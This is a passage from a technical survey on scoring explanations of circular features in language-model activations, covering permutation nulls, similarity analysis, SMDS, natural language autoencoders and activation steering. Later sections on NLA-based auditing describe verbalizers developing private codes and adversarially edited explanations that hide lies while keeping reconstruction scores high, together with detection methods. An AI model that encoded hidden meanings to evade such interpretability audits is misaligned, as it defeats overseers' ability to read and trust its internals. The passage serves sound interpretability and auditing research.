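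The alphabetical ring is a false explanation with a mean resultant length (R̄) of 0.47. This is exactly the median over all possible orders, so it isn't evidence of partial success. The alignment step picks the rotation and direction that best fit the actual positions, so even random orders score above zero on average. If only the rotation is fitted, the average of R̄² over random orders is 1/(n − 1), which is 0.17 for seven days and 0.09 for twelve months. The circular correlation is easier to interpret because it averages zero over random orders.

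The same effect occurs in real activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares language models by how well a rotation matches their vectors for the same words. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, the similarity in late layers was 0.77, but it was still 0.40 when the words were paired at random. Comparing 0.77 with zero would therefore overstate the agreement.

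A score therefore needs a null distribution, which is the set of scores that arrangements with no information would get. For a claim about order, the researcher can shuffle the day names among the predicted positions and recalculate the score each time. There are n! ways to put n names on a ring, but n rotations and two directions give the same arrangement, so the number of distinct cyclic orders is

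(n − 1)! / 2.

| Values on the ring | Distinct cyclic orders | Chance of guessing the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (seasons) | 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 12 | 8% |
| 6 | 60 | 1.7% |
| 7 (weekdays) | 360 | 0.28% |
| 12 (months) | 19,958,400 | 0.000005% |

A perfect score for the four seasons can't confirm that an explanation has the right ring, because a random order is right a third of the time. A ring needs at least six values for a perfect score to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. With seven weekdays, the only orders that reach this level are the correct one and the seven that swap a single pair of neighbours. For twelve months, a random sample of a few thousand orders is enough to estimate the null distribution.

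Shuffling tests whether the predicted order is better than chance, but it doesn't show that the order came from the explanation. A simulator with calendar information from its training could produce the right ring from "days of the week" alone, so evaluators should also compare the score with the scores of shuffled and decoy explanations.

These scores are also much more sensitive to order than to spacing. If every day in the network is within 10 degrees of an evenly spaced position, an explanation that predicts equal gaps has a mean resultant length of at least 0.98. Describing the small irregularities correctly could add at most 0.02. A researcher testing a claim about spacing would have to score the gaps directly.

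### Comparing distances

Alignment is unnecessary if the simulator predicts how far apart the inputs are, because distances stay the same when an arrangement turns, flips or shifts. Neuroscientists have long compared distances for a similar reason. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing activity patterns directly would require matching the measurement points in one brain with those in another, or with the units of a computer model. Comparing tables of distances doesn't require this matching.

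The method is called representational similarity analysis. A researcher measures the response to each stimulus, calculates the distance between every pair of responses, and correlates these distances with those from another brain region or from a model. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes testing a model by comparing its predicted distances with the measured ones. A text explanation can replace the model, with the simulator turning it into predicted distances.

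Researchers also use the method to compare language models with one another. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for most of its experiments and repeats several of them with Procrustes analysis.

Seven days have 21 pairs. On the ideal circle, days that are one, two and three steps apart are at distances of 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95. The simulator can do well without trigonometry. If it predicts the number of steps (1, 2 or 3) as the distance, its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the true distances.

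One can also ask only which of three days is the odd one out. The true answer is the day left over after removing the closest pair. Of the 35 triplets, 14 have two pairs tied for closest, which leaves 21 with a clear answer. For Monday, Wednesday and Sunday, the odd one out is Wednesday if the days form a ring and Sunday if they form a line starting on Monday.

| Predicted arrangement | Correlation of distances | Triplets correct, out of 21 |
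|---|---|---|
| Ring in calendar order | 1 | 21 |
| Ring with two neighbouring days swapped | 0.70 | 16 |
| Straight line in calendar order | 0.48 | 18 |
| Ring in alphabetical order | 0.06 | 7 |

A tie in the predicted distances counts as half a correct answer if one of the tied pairs is the right one. The alphabetical ring does no better than guessing among three days. The two scores rank the middle two explanations in opposite orders. The straight line gets nearly all the triplets right because most of them depend on which days are neighbours, and a line gets only one pair of neighbours wrong, Sunday and Monday. A researcher testing whether a curve closes should therefore include many triplets with days from both ends of the supposed line, or report those triplets separately.

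The 21 distances come from only seven points, so they aren't independent, and the usual significance test would make the correlation look more significant than it is. Shuffling the day names gives a valid test here too.

Distance correlations can also miss some differences in shape. Suppose the points for the seven days formed a ring, but each also stuck out by the same distance in its own direction, at right angles to the ring's plane and to the other days' directions. Every squared distance between two days would grow by the same amount, so a correlation calculated on squared distances would give this shape the same score as a flat ring. If this difference matters, a researcher can compare the distances themselves, allowing only for overall scale.

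### Can a language model supply the distances?

There is good evidence that language models can give useful similarity ratings. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, consonants, tastes and other stimuli. The models saw only text, such as web colour codes. Each prompt included three example ratings from people, and the researchers averaged ten answers for each pair.

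The best model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for colour and loudness, but only 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. Marjieh and colleagues then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that their distances fit a table of similarities. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour wheel, and GPT-3's pitch ratings, after smoothing, produced a spiral that turned once per octave.

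This shows that a simulator can express a closed shape through pairwise answers without producing coordinates. The experiment didn't test whether a simulator can do so from an explanation, because the models used what they already knew about colour and pitch. It also compared their answers with human judgements instead of a network's activations.

Similarity ratings may also fail to behave like distances. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgements break the mathematical rules for distances. For example, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, but a simulator could rate "Monday and Tuesday" differently from "Tuesday and Monday". True distances between activations always follow the rules, so violations can only lower the score. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging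 the ratings would remove this asymmetry.

### Testing a named shape

The closest existing work to a test of a geometric explanation starts with a shape and measures how well activations fit it. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, call their method SMDS. The researcher gives each input a label y between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of the year that has passed, and chooses a rule for the distance between two labels. For a circle, the rule is

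d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), with δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

Multidimensional scaling turns these ideal distances into ideal positions. A regression then finds the linear map W that best takes the activations x to those positions. On activations that the regression has not seen, the method calculates the stress,

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²,

where the sums run over pairs. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher is better. They compared seven rules: a line, a half circle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a circle with discrete steps, and a set of equally distant clusters.

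They applied the method to eight tasks about time. In a typical prompt, three people donate clothes on different dates, and the model has to name the one who did it first. The main models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, with larger Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters as a check. The winning shapes mostly agreed across models and made sense:

| Information in the prompt | Best-fitting shape |
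|---|---|
| Date in the year | Circle |
| Time of day | Circle |
| Event in the twentieth century | Half circle |
| Duration, or how often something happens | Logarithmic line |
| Season, when the question asks about seasons | Clusters |

The logarithmic result may reflect the choice of labels, because Tiblias and colleagues used durations that were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically.

The best shape often led by only a small margin. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B, the circle scored 2.27, the discrete circle 2.21, the half circle 2.15, the line 1.85 and the clusters 0.46. In ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times, the best shape was usually not significantly better than the next one or two. When Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times, the best shape was significantly ahead in every task but one. Since researchers can choose how many times to resample, this is better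 evidence that the ranking is stable than that the gap is large. Clusters are clearly a bad description of the dates, but the evidence that the dates form a closed curve is weaker.

For the duration task with a linear shape, the three main models scored between 2.17 and 2.60 with the real labels and about 0.5 with random labels as a control. So the regression can't fit arbitrary labels well when there are many different labels.

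With few labels, a linear map can fit almost any shape. One task had only two labels for months, warm and cold, and Tiblias and colleagues point out that any shape can accommodate two clusters. Something similar seems to have happened with the four seasons, where six of the seven shapes scored between 6.2 and 6.9 in Llama-3.2-3B. If the seasons are well separated in enough dimensions of the model's activations, a linear map can move each one wherever the chosen shape requires.

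This is a serious problem for weekdays. If the average activations for the seven days differ in six independent directions, a linear map can place the days in any order, including alphabetical order. Testing on new sentences wouldn't reveal this, because they would contain the same seven days. The researcher could leave out whole days when fitting the map, or first restrict the activations to the plane of the circle. Procrustes analysis in that plane is stricter, since it can't stretch one axis more than another.

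The shape also depended on the token and the question. At the last word of a date, Llama-3.2-3B represented the dates as a circle. At the end of the prompt, the dates still formed a circle if the question was who came first, but formed clusters if it was who did something in a particular season. An explanation that mentions a shape should therefore specify where in the text the shape applies, and should be tested on activations from the same place.

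Adding noise inside the two-dimensional subspace that the method found for dates made Llama-3.2-3B less accurate, while the same noise in small random subspaces had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses information in that subspace, though the experiment doesn't show that the circular arrangement itself matters.

SMDS doesn't yet score written explanations, because the researcher supplies the shape to test. Another proposal is to have a language model read an explanation such as "the dates form a closed loop" and choose the matching distance rule. The score would be how well that rule fits compared with the others. The rest of the method is easy to try, because UKP Lab's *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* is a ready-made Python package.

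The method can also score shapes other than curves. For prompts about cities, Tiblias and colleagues compared four rules based on latitude and longitude. In Llama-3.2-3B, a sphere scored highest (2.29), followed by distances along the Earth's surface (2.12), a cylinder (2.07) and a flat map (1.93).

### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it credits | What it ignores | Simulator answers for 7 days | For 12 months |
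|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, with Procrustes or circular scores | Order and approximate spacing | Starting point, direction and size | 7 | 12 |
| Distances | Relative positions and overall shape | Starting point, direction and size | 21 | 66 |
| Triplets | Which inputs are closest together | Exact distances | 35 | 220 |
| SMDS | Whether a named shape fits | Any stretching that a linear map can undo | 1 choice of shape | 1 choice of shape |

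For weekdays, predicted positions are the best place to start because they need far fewer answers than distances or triplets and give a score for the claim that simulation scoring misses. The answer counts in the table are minimums. With ten ratings per pair, as in the experiment by Marjieh and colleagues, the distances between seven days would take 210 answers.

Distances are more useful than positions for a curve that bends through many dimensions. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six coordinates, which a simulator is unlikely to get right from a verbal description. The simulator could more easily predict that counts of 40 and 45 are close together and that similarity falls and then rises again as the gap between counts grows. Comparing all 150 counts with each other would require 11,175 pairs, but 15 counts spread along the curve would require only 105.

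SMDS requires little work from the simulator but the most from the researcher, who has to label every input and supply good alternative shapes. An explanation can score higher than six wrong shapes and still be wrong if the researcher didn't include the right one.

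## Scoring by rebuilding the activation from the explanation

Scoring predicted positions or distances requires finding the feature's manifold first. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) skip that step by using the whole activation vector as the target. One model describes the vector in words, a second turns the words back into a vector, and the score measures how close the result is to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it to audit Claude models before release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

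An NLA explanation describes one activation at one token, while the explanations discussed so far describe what a neuron, latent or feature responds to across many texts. This difference limits what an NLA score can test.

### Training and scoring step by step

Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target model, the one under study. Training repeats four steps:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researcher records its activation vector h at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. The vector is rescaled to length 1.
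2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z, made up of a few short passages.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, but not the original text, and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward.

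Unmodified copies didn't work because the verbalizer had never received an activation as input and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read the source texts and summarise what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then fine-tuned both copies on those summaries as a warm start. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from its warm-start style, since the reward doesn't require readable text.

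The score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many tokens. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because an activation depends heavily on the last few words. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the source text instead of an explanation. It reached 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations of 12 tokens.

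### Credit for the day, but not for the circle

A score based on distance from the centre can't distinguish "Tuesday" from "Friday", even though their activation vectors differ. An explanation that names the right day lets the reconstructor return a vector closer to the original, so the explanation can score higher for identifying the position.

Some evidence suggests that NLA text follows the direction of a vector. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the results to released verbalizers for four open models. At the best token position, 80 to 87 percent of the explanations contained the expected fourth word, and almost none contained the subtracted word. The test used relations such as capitals and past tenses, so it doesn't show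 how well a verbalizer reads an angle on a circle.

The score comes from the word "Tuesday", not from any statement about geometry. The reconstructor has learned where Tuesday's activations lie from thousands of examples, so the explanation doesn't have to mention an angle or a circle. Adding "the seven days form a ring in calendar order" wouldn't improve the score, because it is equally true of all seven days and doesn't help the reconstructor tell them apart.

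Training would probably remove such a sentence. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (2026), Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start explanation for Qwen2.5-7B. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 of about 780 rounds. They attribute this to the text's 150-token limit, since words that vary with the activation make better use of the space. A sentence about the ring would have the same disadvantage, even if it were true.

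One could give the reconstructor seven explanations that differ only in the day and check whether the seven outputs form a ring. This would show what the reconstructor has learned, but not whether anyone has described it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list the geometry of representations among what NLAs can't currently reveal.

### A small plane in a large vector

Even the credit for position may be too small to notice. If a plane holds a share w of the variance, the score splits into two parts:

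FVE = w × FVE(plane) + (1 − w) × FVE(rest)

Suppose, for illustration, that the weekday plane holds 2 percent of the variance among tokens that name a day. The table shows the effect of different statements about a Tuesday that lies on the ideal circle. It assumes that the reconstructor places each day exactly and returns the centre if the explanation names no day.

| Day named in the explanation | FVE in the plane | Change in the whole score |
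|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 | +0.020 |
| Wednesday | 0.25 | +0.005 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | −1.45 | −0.029 |
| Friday | −2.80 | −0.056 |

Getting the angle exactly right raises the score by at most 0.02 compared with leaving the day out. The average score would rise much less in ordinary text, where few tokens name a day.

A possible repair is to measure the error only inside the feature's subspace. Let P be the projection onto the weekday plane, found beforehand on separate text. The score would be

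FVE(plane) = 1 − Σ‖P(h − ĥ)‖² / Σ‖P(h − h̄)‖²,

where the sums run only over tokens that name a day and h̄ is the average for those tokens. The right day would then be worth up to 1 instead of 0.02. This is a proposal, and it gives up one advantage of NLAs, because someone has to find the plane first. The reconstructor might also need extra training, since whole-vector training gives it little reason to place the days precisely.

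Real activations would keep the score below 1, because activations for the same day are scattered. Gupta and colleagues measured this scatter as 0.65 of the circle's radius. If all days are equally common, an explanation that only names the day could therefore account for at most 1 / (1 + 0.65²), or 70 percent, of the variance in the plane. Subtracting the shift caused by the preceding text would raise the limit to 95 percent. A researcher should compare a subspace score with the relevant limit instead of with 1.

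Scoring inside the plane fixes the problem of size, but it still compares one activation at a time, so it gives no credit for describing the ring.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to recover the activation. In their example, an explanation lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and interprets the state as a decision to deliver bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The interpretation is a claim about what the state does, but replacing it with a false one changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the reconstructed vector.

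The weekday feature has the same problem. An explanation could reconstruct the activation very well because it contains "Tuesday", which identifies the activation, even if it also contains "The model will add days by moving round the circle". That second part describes a computation, and experiments by Feucht and colleagues suggest it is false for Llama-3.1-8B.

Šekrst and Geld report no experiment, but Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related claim on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He used the reconstructor to turn competing explanations into vectors and checked which was closer to the real activation. The correct explanation's vector was closer in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations, but in only 60.2 percent of comparisons with copies of itself that had one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark".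 With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Unfamiliar wording doesn't seem to be the cause. When another model rewrote the explanation without changing its meaning, the loss was only 2.1 percent of the loss from substituting an explanation of a different conversation.

The 60.2 percent figure depends on Denamganaï's assumption that the verbalizer's original claim is true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the source text did not support 92.6 percent of the checkable claims from a released NLA for the same model. If the original claim is also false, there is no reason to expect it to score higher than the alternative. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reconstruction is insensitive to single details, but weaker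 evidence about how well it separates true claims from false ones.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar result in a larger audit, which changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in explanations from a Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Activations rebuilt from the original explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 2.1 percent of the changes lowered that score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing had little effect, while masking the content words made the score collapse, so the general topic seems to matter far more to the score than the details.

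The 2.1 percent is a lower bound, because in a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method detected that topic only 28 percent of the time. Some details may also be missing from the activation, and no reconstructor could use those. Scoring a claim about position therefore first requires checking that a probe can read the day from the activation.

### Confabulation and reconstruction

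NLA explanations often make false claims about the text the target model was reading, which researchers call confabulation. Claims about the theme are usually more accurate than claims about details. Zhang and Turner give Anthropic's accuracy figures for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA as 64 percent for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for other details. The day of the week is a detail, so claims about position are likely to be among the less reliable.

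The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one.

Confabulation rose in smaller open models. Zhang and Turner found that the share of accurate claims fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models and tracked an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Its correlation with FVE during training was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. The index and FVE both changed as training went on, so these correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

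In one experiment, Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on false statements, which they produced by asking Claude to write nonsense related to each text. This NLA began reinforcement learning with an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a normal one. By the end it had reached 0.68, compared with 0.70, although 99.3 percent of its claims were still inaccurate. The final difference of 0.02 is no bigger than the most a perfect weekday angle could add in the example above.

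Part of the explanation may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA using only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, and it reached 0.67. False details can also raise the score if they are related to the truth. In the table for the weekday plane, calling a Tuesday "Wednesday" scores 0.25, while leaving out the day scores 0, because squared error is lower for guesses closer to the true value.

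The explanations become more informative as training proceeds. Lek and colleagues had a language model answer questions using either the correct explanation or the explanation of a similar text with a different answer. The advantage of the correct explanation roughly doubled during training. But in Bazzani and Mossing's tests, after the first 100 rounds, explanations became worse at revealing how a model solved maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving.

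### Why two opposite angles earn nothing

Lek and colleagues also prove that reconstruction can't reward some kinds of correct information, however good the reconstructor is. Suppose that several activations H are compatible with an explanation z, and let μ be their average. If the reconstructor returns a vector u, and both H and u have length 1, the expected error is

E‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 μ·u.

The best u points in the same direction as μ, which gives an error of 2 − 2‖μ‖. If μ is zero, every u gives an error of 2. The best possible reward therefore depends only on μ, the average of the compatible activations. A more detailed explanation doesn't increase that reward if it leaves the average unchanged.

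The circle of months shows how much information this can miss. January and July are opposite each other, so their average is the centre, which is also the average of all twelve months. The explanation "January or July" therefore gives the same best prediction in the plane as "a month", even though it rules out ten months.

The plane is only part of the vector, so the prediction inside it can have any length. For months evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the best possible FVE is ‖μ‖², where μ is now the average position in the plane.

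| Explanation | Months it allows | ‖μ‖ | Best FVE in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A month" | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| "The first month of a quarter" | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "January or July" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "January or February" | 2 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| "January" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"January or July" scores 0 and "January or February" scores 0.93, although each leaves two possibilities. Weekdays have no exact opposites, but the result is similar. "Tuesday or Friday" could score at most 0.05, and "Monday or Tuesday" could score at most 0.81.

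This problem affects explanations that narrow down the possibilities without identifying one region, such as "the first month of a quarter", but not explanations that name a single day or month. It doesn't by itself explain confabulation, because including a false detail is a different failure from getting no reward for a correct one.

### Rewarding the whole distribution with Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues' remedy, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to model all the activations compatible with an explanation instead of returning a single vector. It mixes the real activation x, after a fixed rescaling, with random noise ε:

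x_t = a x + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor receives the noisy activation, the noise level and the explanation, and estimates the noise. Suppose a noisy activation lies about equally close to January and April. The explanation "January or July" rules out April, so the reconstructor can move its estimate towards January. This reduces the error, even though the average of January and July is the centre of the circle.

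The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, with λ = log(a² / b²) running from −8 to 8

Here ε̂ is the estimated noise. With an ideal reconstructor, the average gain from an explanation is close to the amount of information it gives about the activation. An explanation that identifies which of the six opposite pairs a month belongs to would gain about log 6, or 1.79 nats (2.58 bits), but would gain nothing under point reconstruction.

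In the experiments, Flow-NLA kept most of the standard method's usefulness and reduced confabulation. The table compares it with the NLAs that Lek and colleagues retrained. "Unsupported claims" includes claims that the source text contradicts. The last two columns show how often a language model could identify properties of the text from the explanation.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Properties identified, standard | Properties identified, Flow-NLA |
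|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is an improvement, but well over half of the checkable claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues point out that the new reward is still higher for text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the source supports it. They relied on automated judges, and technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

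Flow-NLA could in principle also reward a description of shape, because a shape is a property of a whole distribution. A reconstructor could assign higher probability to the real activations when given "seven evenly spaced points on a ring" than when given "seven points on a line". But a trained reconstructor would already have learned the ring, so the words "day of the week" would be enough. Testing the description would require a reconstructor trained without weekday activations, so that the shape had to come from the text. Lek and colleagues didn't attempt this.

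### Independent readers, factuality rewards and decodable models

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together can develop a private code, in which false wording reliably stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks where he knew the true content of every activation. He detected them by switching to a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. After the switch, the share of claims in the coded text that affected reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while the share for true claims did not fall similarly.

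The evidence from full-sized NLAs is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and Denamganaï's paraphrase test gave a similar result. It is still sensible to check claims about position with an independent reader. If "Thursday" in an explanation had come to stand for Tuesday, the original reconstructor would return the right angle, but a new one wouldn't. An independent reader can't catch false claims that have no effect on reconstruction, though.

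Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded accuracy directly. For 50 rounds at the end of training, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the explanations for true and false claims. This substantially improved accuracy, with little loss on most other tests. But when they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. Vagueness would be a problem for geometric explanations, because "a day of the week" is more likely to be true than "Tuesday" but doesn't give a position. Denamganaï proposes adding a reward for distinguishing true explanations from closely matched false ones, which should favour specific claims, but he hasn't tested it.

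Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, changes the target model. During the target model's training, it adds simple linear predictors that must read chosen facts from the activations:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

The weight w controls how much the second term matters. On the artificial tasks, new probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly, new verbalizers stated them correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

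The results were weaker on Pythia-160M. New probes detected the 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. RECAP raised language-modelling loss by about 0.01 nats, too small to distinguish from zero. But a new verbalizer's output was correct about the chosen content only 44 to 46 percent of the time, compared with near zero without RECAP.

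The probes provide a separate check on the text. Dingeto had an adversary edit explanations to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87 percent of the usual penalty for a lie. A RECAP probe still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for a probe on the ordinary model.

RECAP has a drawback for shapes that a network has learned on its own, because someone must choose the facts in advance and the extra training changes the activations. Predictors that only have to tell the seven days of the week apart don't require the days to stay in a ring, so the training could alter the arrangement the explanation was supposed to describe.

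## Scoring by changing the activation and predicting the effect

A reconstruction score barely changes when an explanation makes a false claim about what the model does with an activation, such as "the model adds days by moving round the circle". Researchers can test such a claim by changing the activation and checking whether the output changes as the claim implies.

Suppose an explanation claims that the activations for the days of the week form a ring in calendar order, and that the angle determines which day the model uses. Rotating the activation for "Monday" by one seventh of a circle should then make the model answer as if the question had mentioned Tuesday, or Sunday if the rotation goes the other way. A simulator could use the explanation to predict the new output, and the score would be how closely the prediction matches the measured output.

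### Explanations as causal claims

An early version of this test appeared in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which examined GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Its "intervention mode" treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron represents a concept the model uses to produce its answer. Suppose the explanation is "years". The model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher then reruns that prompt with the neuron set to its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, the answer should change to 2001. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

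On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as swapping random ones. Swapping a single neuron did not change the answer on any task tested. Neurons may be too small a unit for this test.

Later versions apply the idea to SAE latents. Paulo and colleagues had a model write text with and without a change to a latent. Their score measures how much more likely a second model finds the explanation z after reading the changed text:

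S = E[log p(z | text with the change) − log p(z | text without it)]

They compared changes of equal strength, because a strong enough change forces the model to write the same words every time, which makes any latent's effect easy to describe. Some latents scored higher on this test than on fuzzing. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had no simple explanation in terms of the text that activates it, but activating it made the model write words related to reputation. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a judge model reads the explanation and has to pick out the text produced by amplifying that latent from texts produced by amplifying random latents.

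These methods change only a latent's strength, which corresponds to the radius on the weekday circle. Amplifying the feature would therefore test a claim about whether it is present. Testing a claim about its position on the circle requires rotating the activation to a different angle.

### A score for moves round the circle

The following score is a proposal, because the published experiments that move activations round a circle don't involve text explanations.

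1. Average the activations for each day on separate text, and fit a closed curve σ(u) through the seven averages, where u is the position on the curve.
2. Choose a prompt such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and replace the activation a on the word "Monday" with a + σ(u) − c, where c is Monday's average. This moves the day and leaves the rest of the activation alone.
3. Give the simulator the explanation, the prompt and the size of the move, and ask for the probability of each of the seven days and of any other answer.
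4. Record the model's own probabilities for the same eight outcomes.
5. Calculate the Hellinger distance between the two lists, and average it over many prompts and moves.

For predicted probabilities p and measured probabilities q, the Hellinger distance is

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ].

The distance is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used this distance and the same eight outcomes to compare outputs in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*.

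Step 3 should describe the move as a turn, such as "one seventh of a circle from Monday", so that the simulator has to use the explanation to identify the day at that position. If the description names the destination, as in "to Tuesday's position", the explanation "days of the week" is enough to predict the answer. The direction of the turn is arbitrary, so the researcher can score all the moves in both directions and keep the better average.

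The table shows four predictions for this move. In this invented example, the model's measured output is 80 percent Thursday, 10 percent Wednesday, 5 percent Friday and 5 percent other answers. Three of the predictions put 90 percent on one day and 5 percent on each of the days before and after it.

| Explanation | Main prediction | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ring in calendar order | Thursday | 0.18 |
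| "Days of the week", with no arrangement | All seven days equally | 0.68 |
| The model doesn't use this feature | Wednesday, as before the move | 0.71 |
| Ring in alphabetical order | Monday | 1 |

The calendar ring now scores better than the alphabetical ring, which a simulation score can't achieve.

The Hellinger distance gives no credit for near misses when the probabilities don't overlap. If the model is certain of Thursday, a certain prediction of Friday scores the same as a certain prediction of Sunday. A researcher who wants partial credit could add a penalty based on the number of days between the two answers.

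The prompt also has to make the model name a day. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B assigned the seven day names 74 percent of its probability after arithmetic questions, but 2 percent at the end of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." With so little probability on the days, even a prediction that got every day wrong would have a distance of only about 0.14.

No one has tested whether a language model can make such predictions from a description of a shape. The nearest evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, in which Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict whether swapping an activation would change a target model's output, and what the new output would be. The fine-tuned models received the swapped-in activation itself instead of a text explanation, so their success doesn't depend on a correct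 description of the activation.

### Moving the day in arithmetic questions

Such changes to the activation are feasible. Engels and colleagues used questions such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all seven days and steps of one to seven days, along with similar questions about months. For each question, they located the circle within the five directions in which the activations varied most, and replaced the day's point with the ideal point for another day. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all questions so that the model couldn't recover the original day from it.

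Moving the activation was tested on 294 combinations of a weekday question and a replacement day, by measuring how far it shifted the model's preference from the old answer to the new one. It worked well in the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B but stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. An explanation therefore has to specify the layer and token at which its prediction applies.

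The model also has to be able to do the task. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so changing the day on that circle would be a weak test of whether an explanation is right. Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 29.

The score also depends on how the researcher finds the circle. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane that Engels and colleagues found by grouping SAE latents worked slightly less well than a circle fitted directly to the questions. But when they used both at layer 6, the SAE plane still worked and the fitted circle had almost no effect. A correct explanation could therefore get a poor score if the researcher fits the circle badly.

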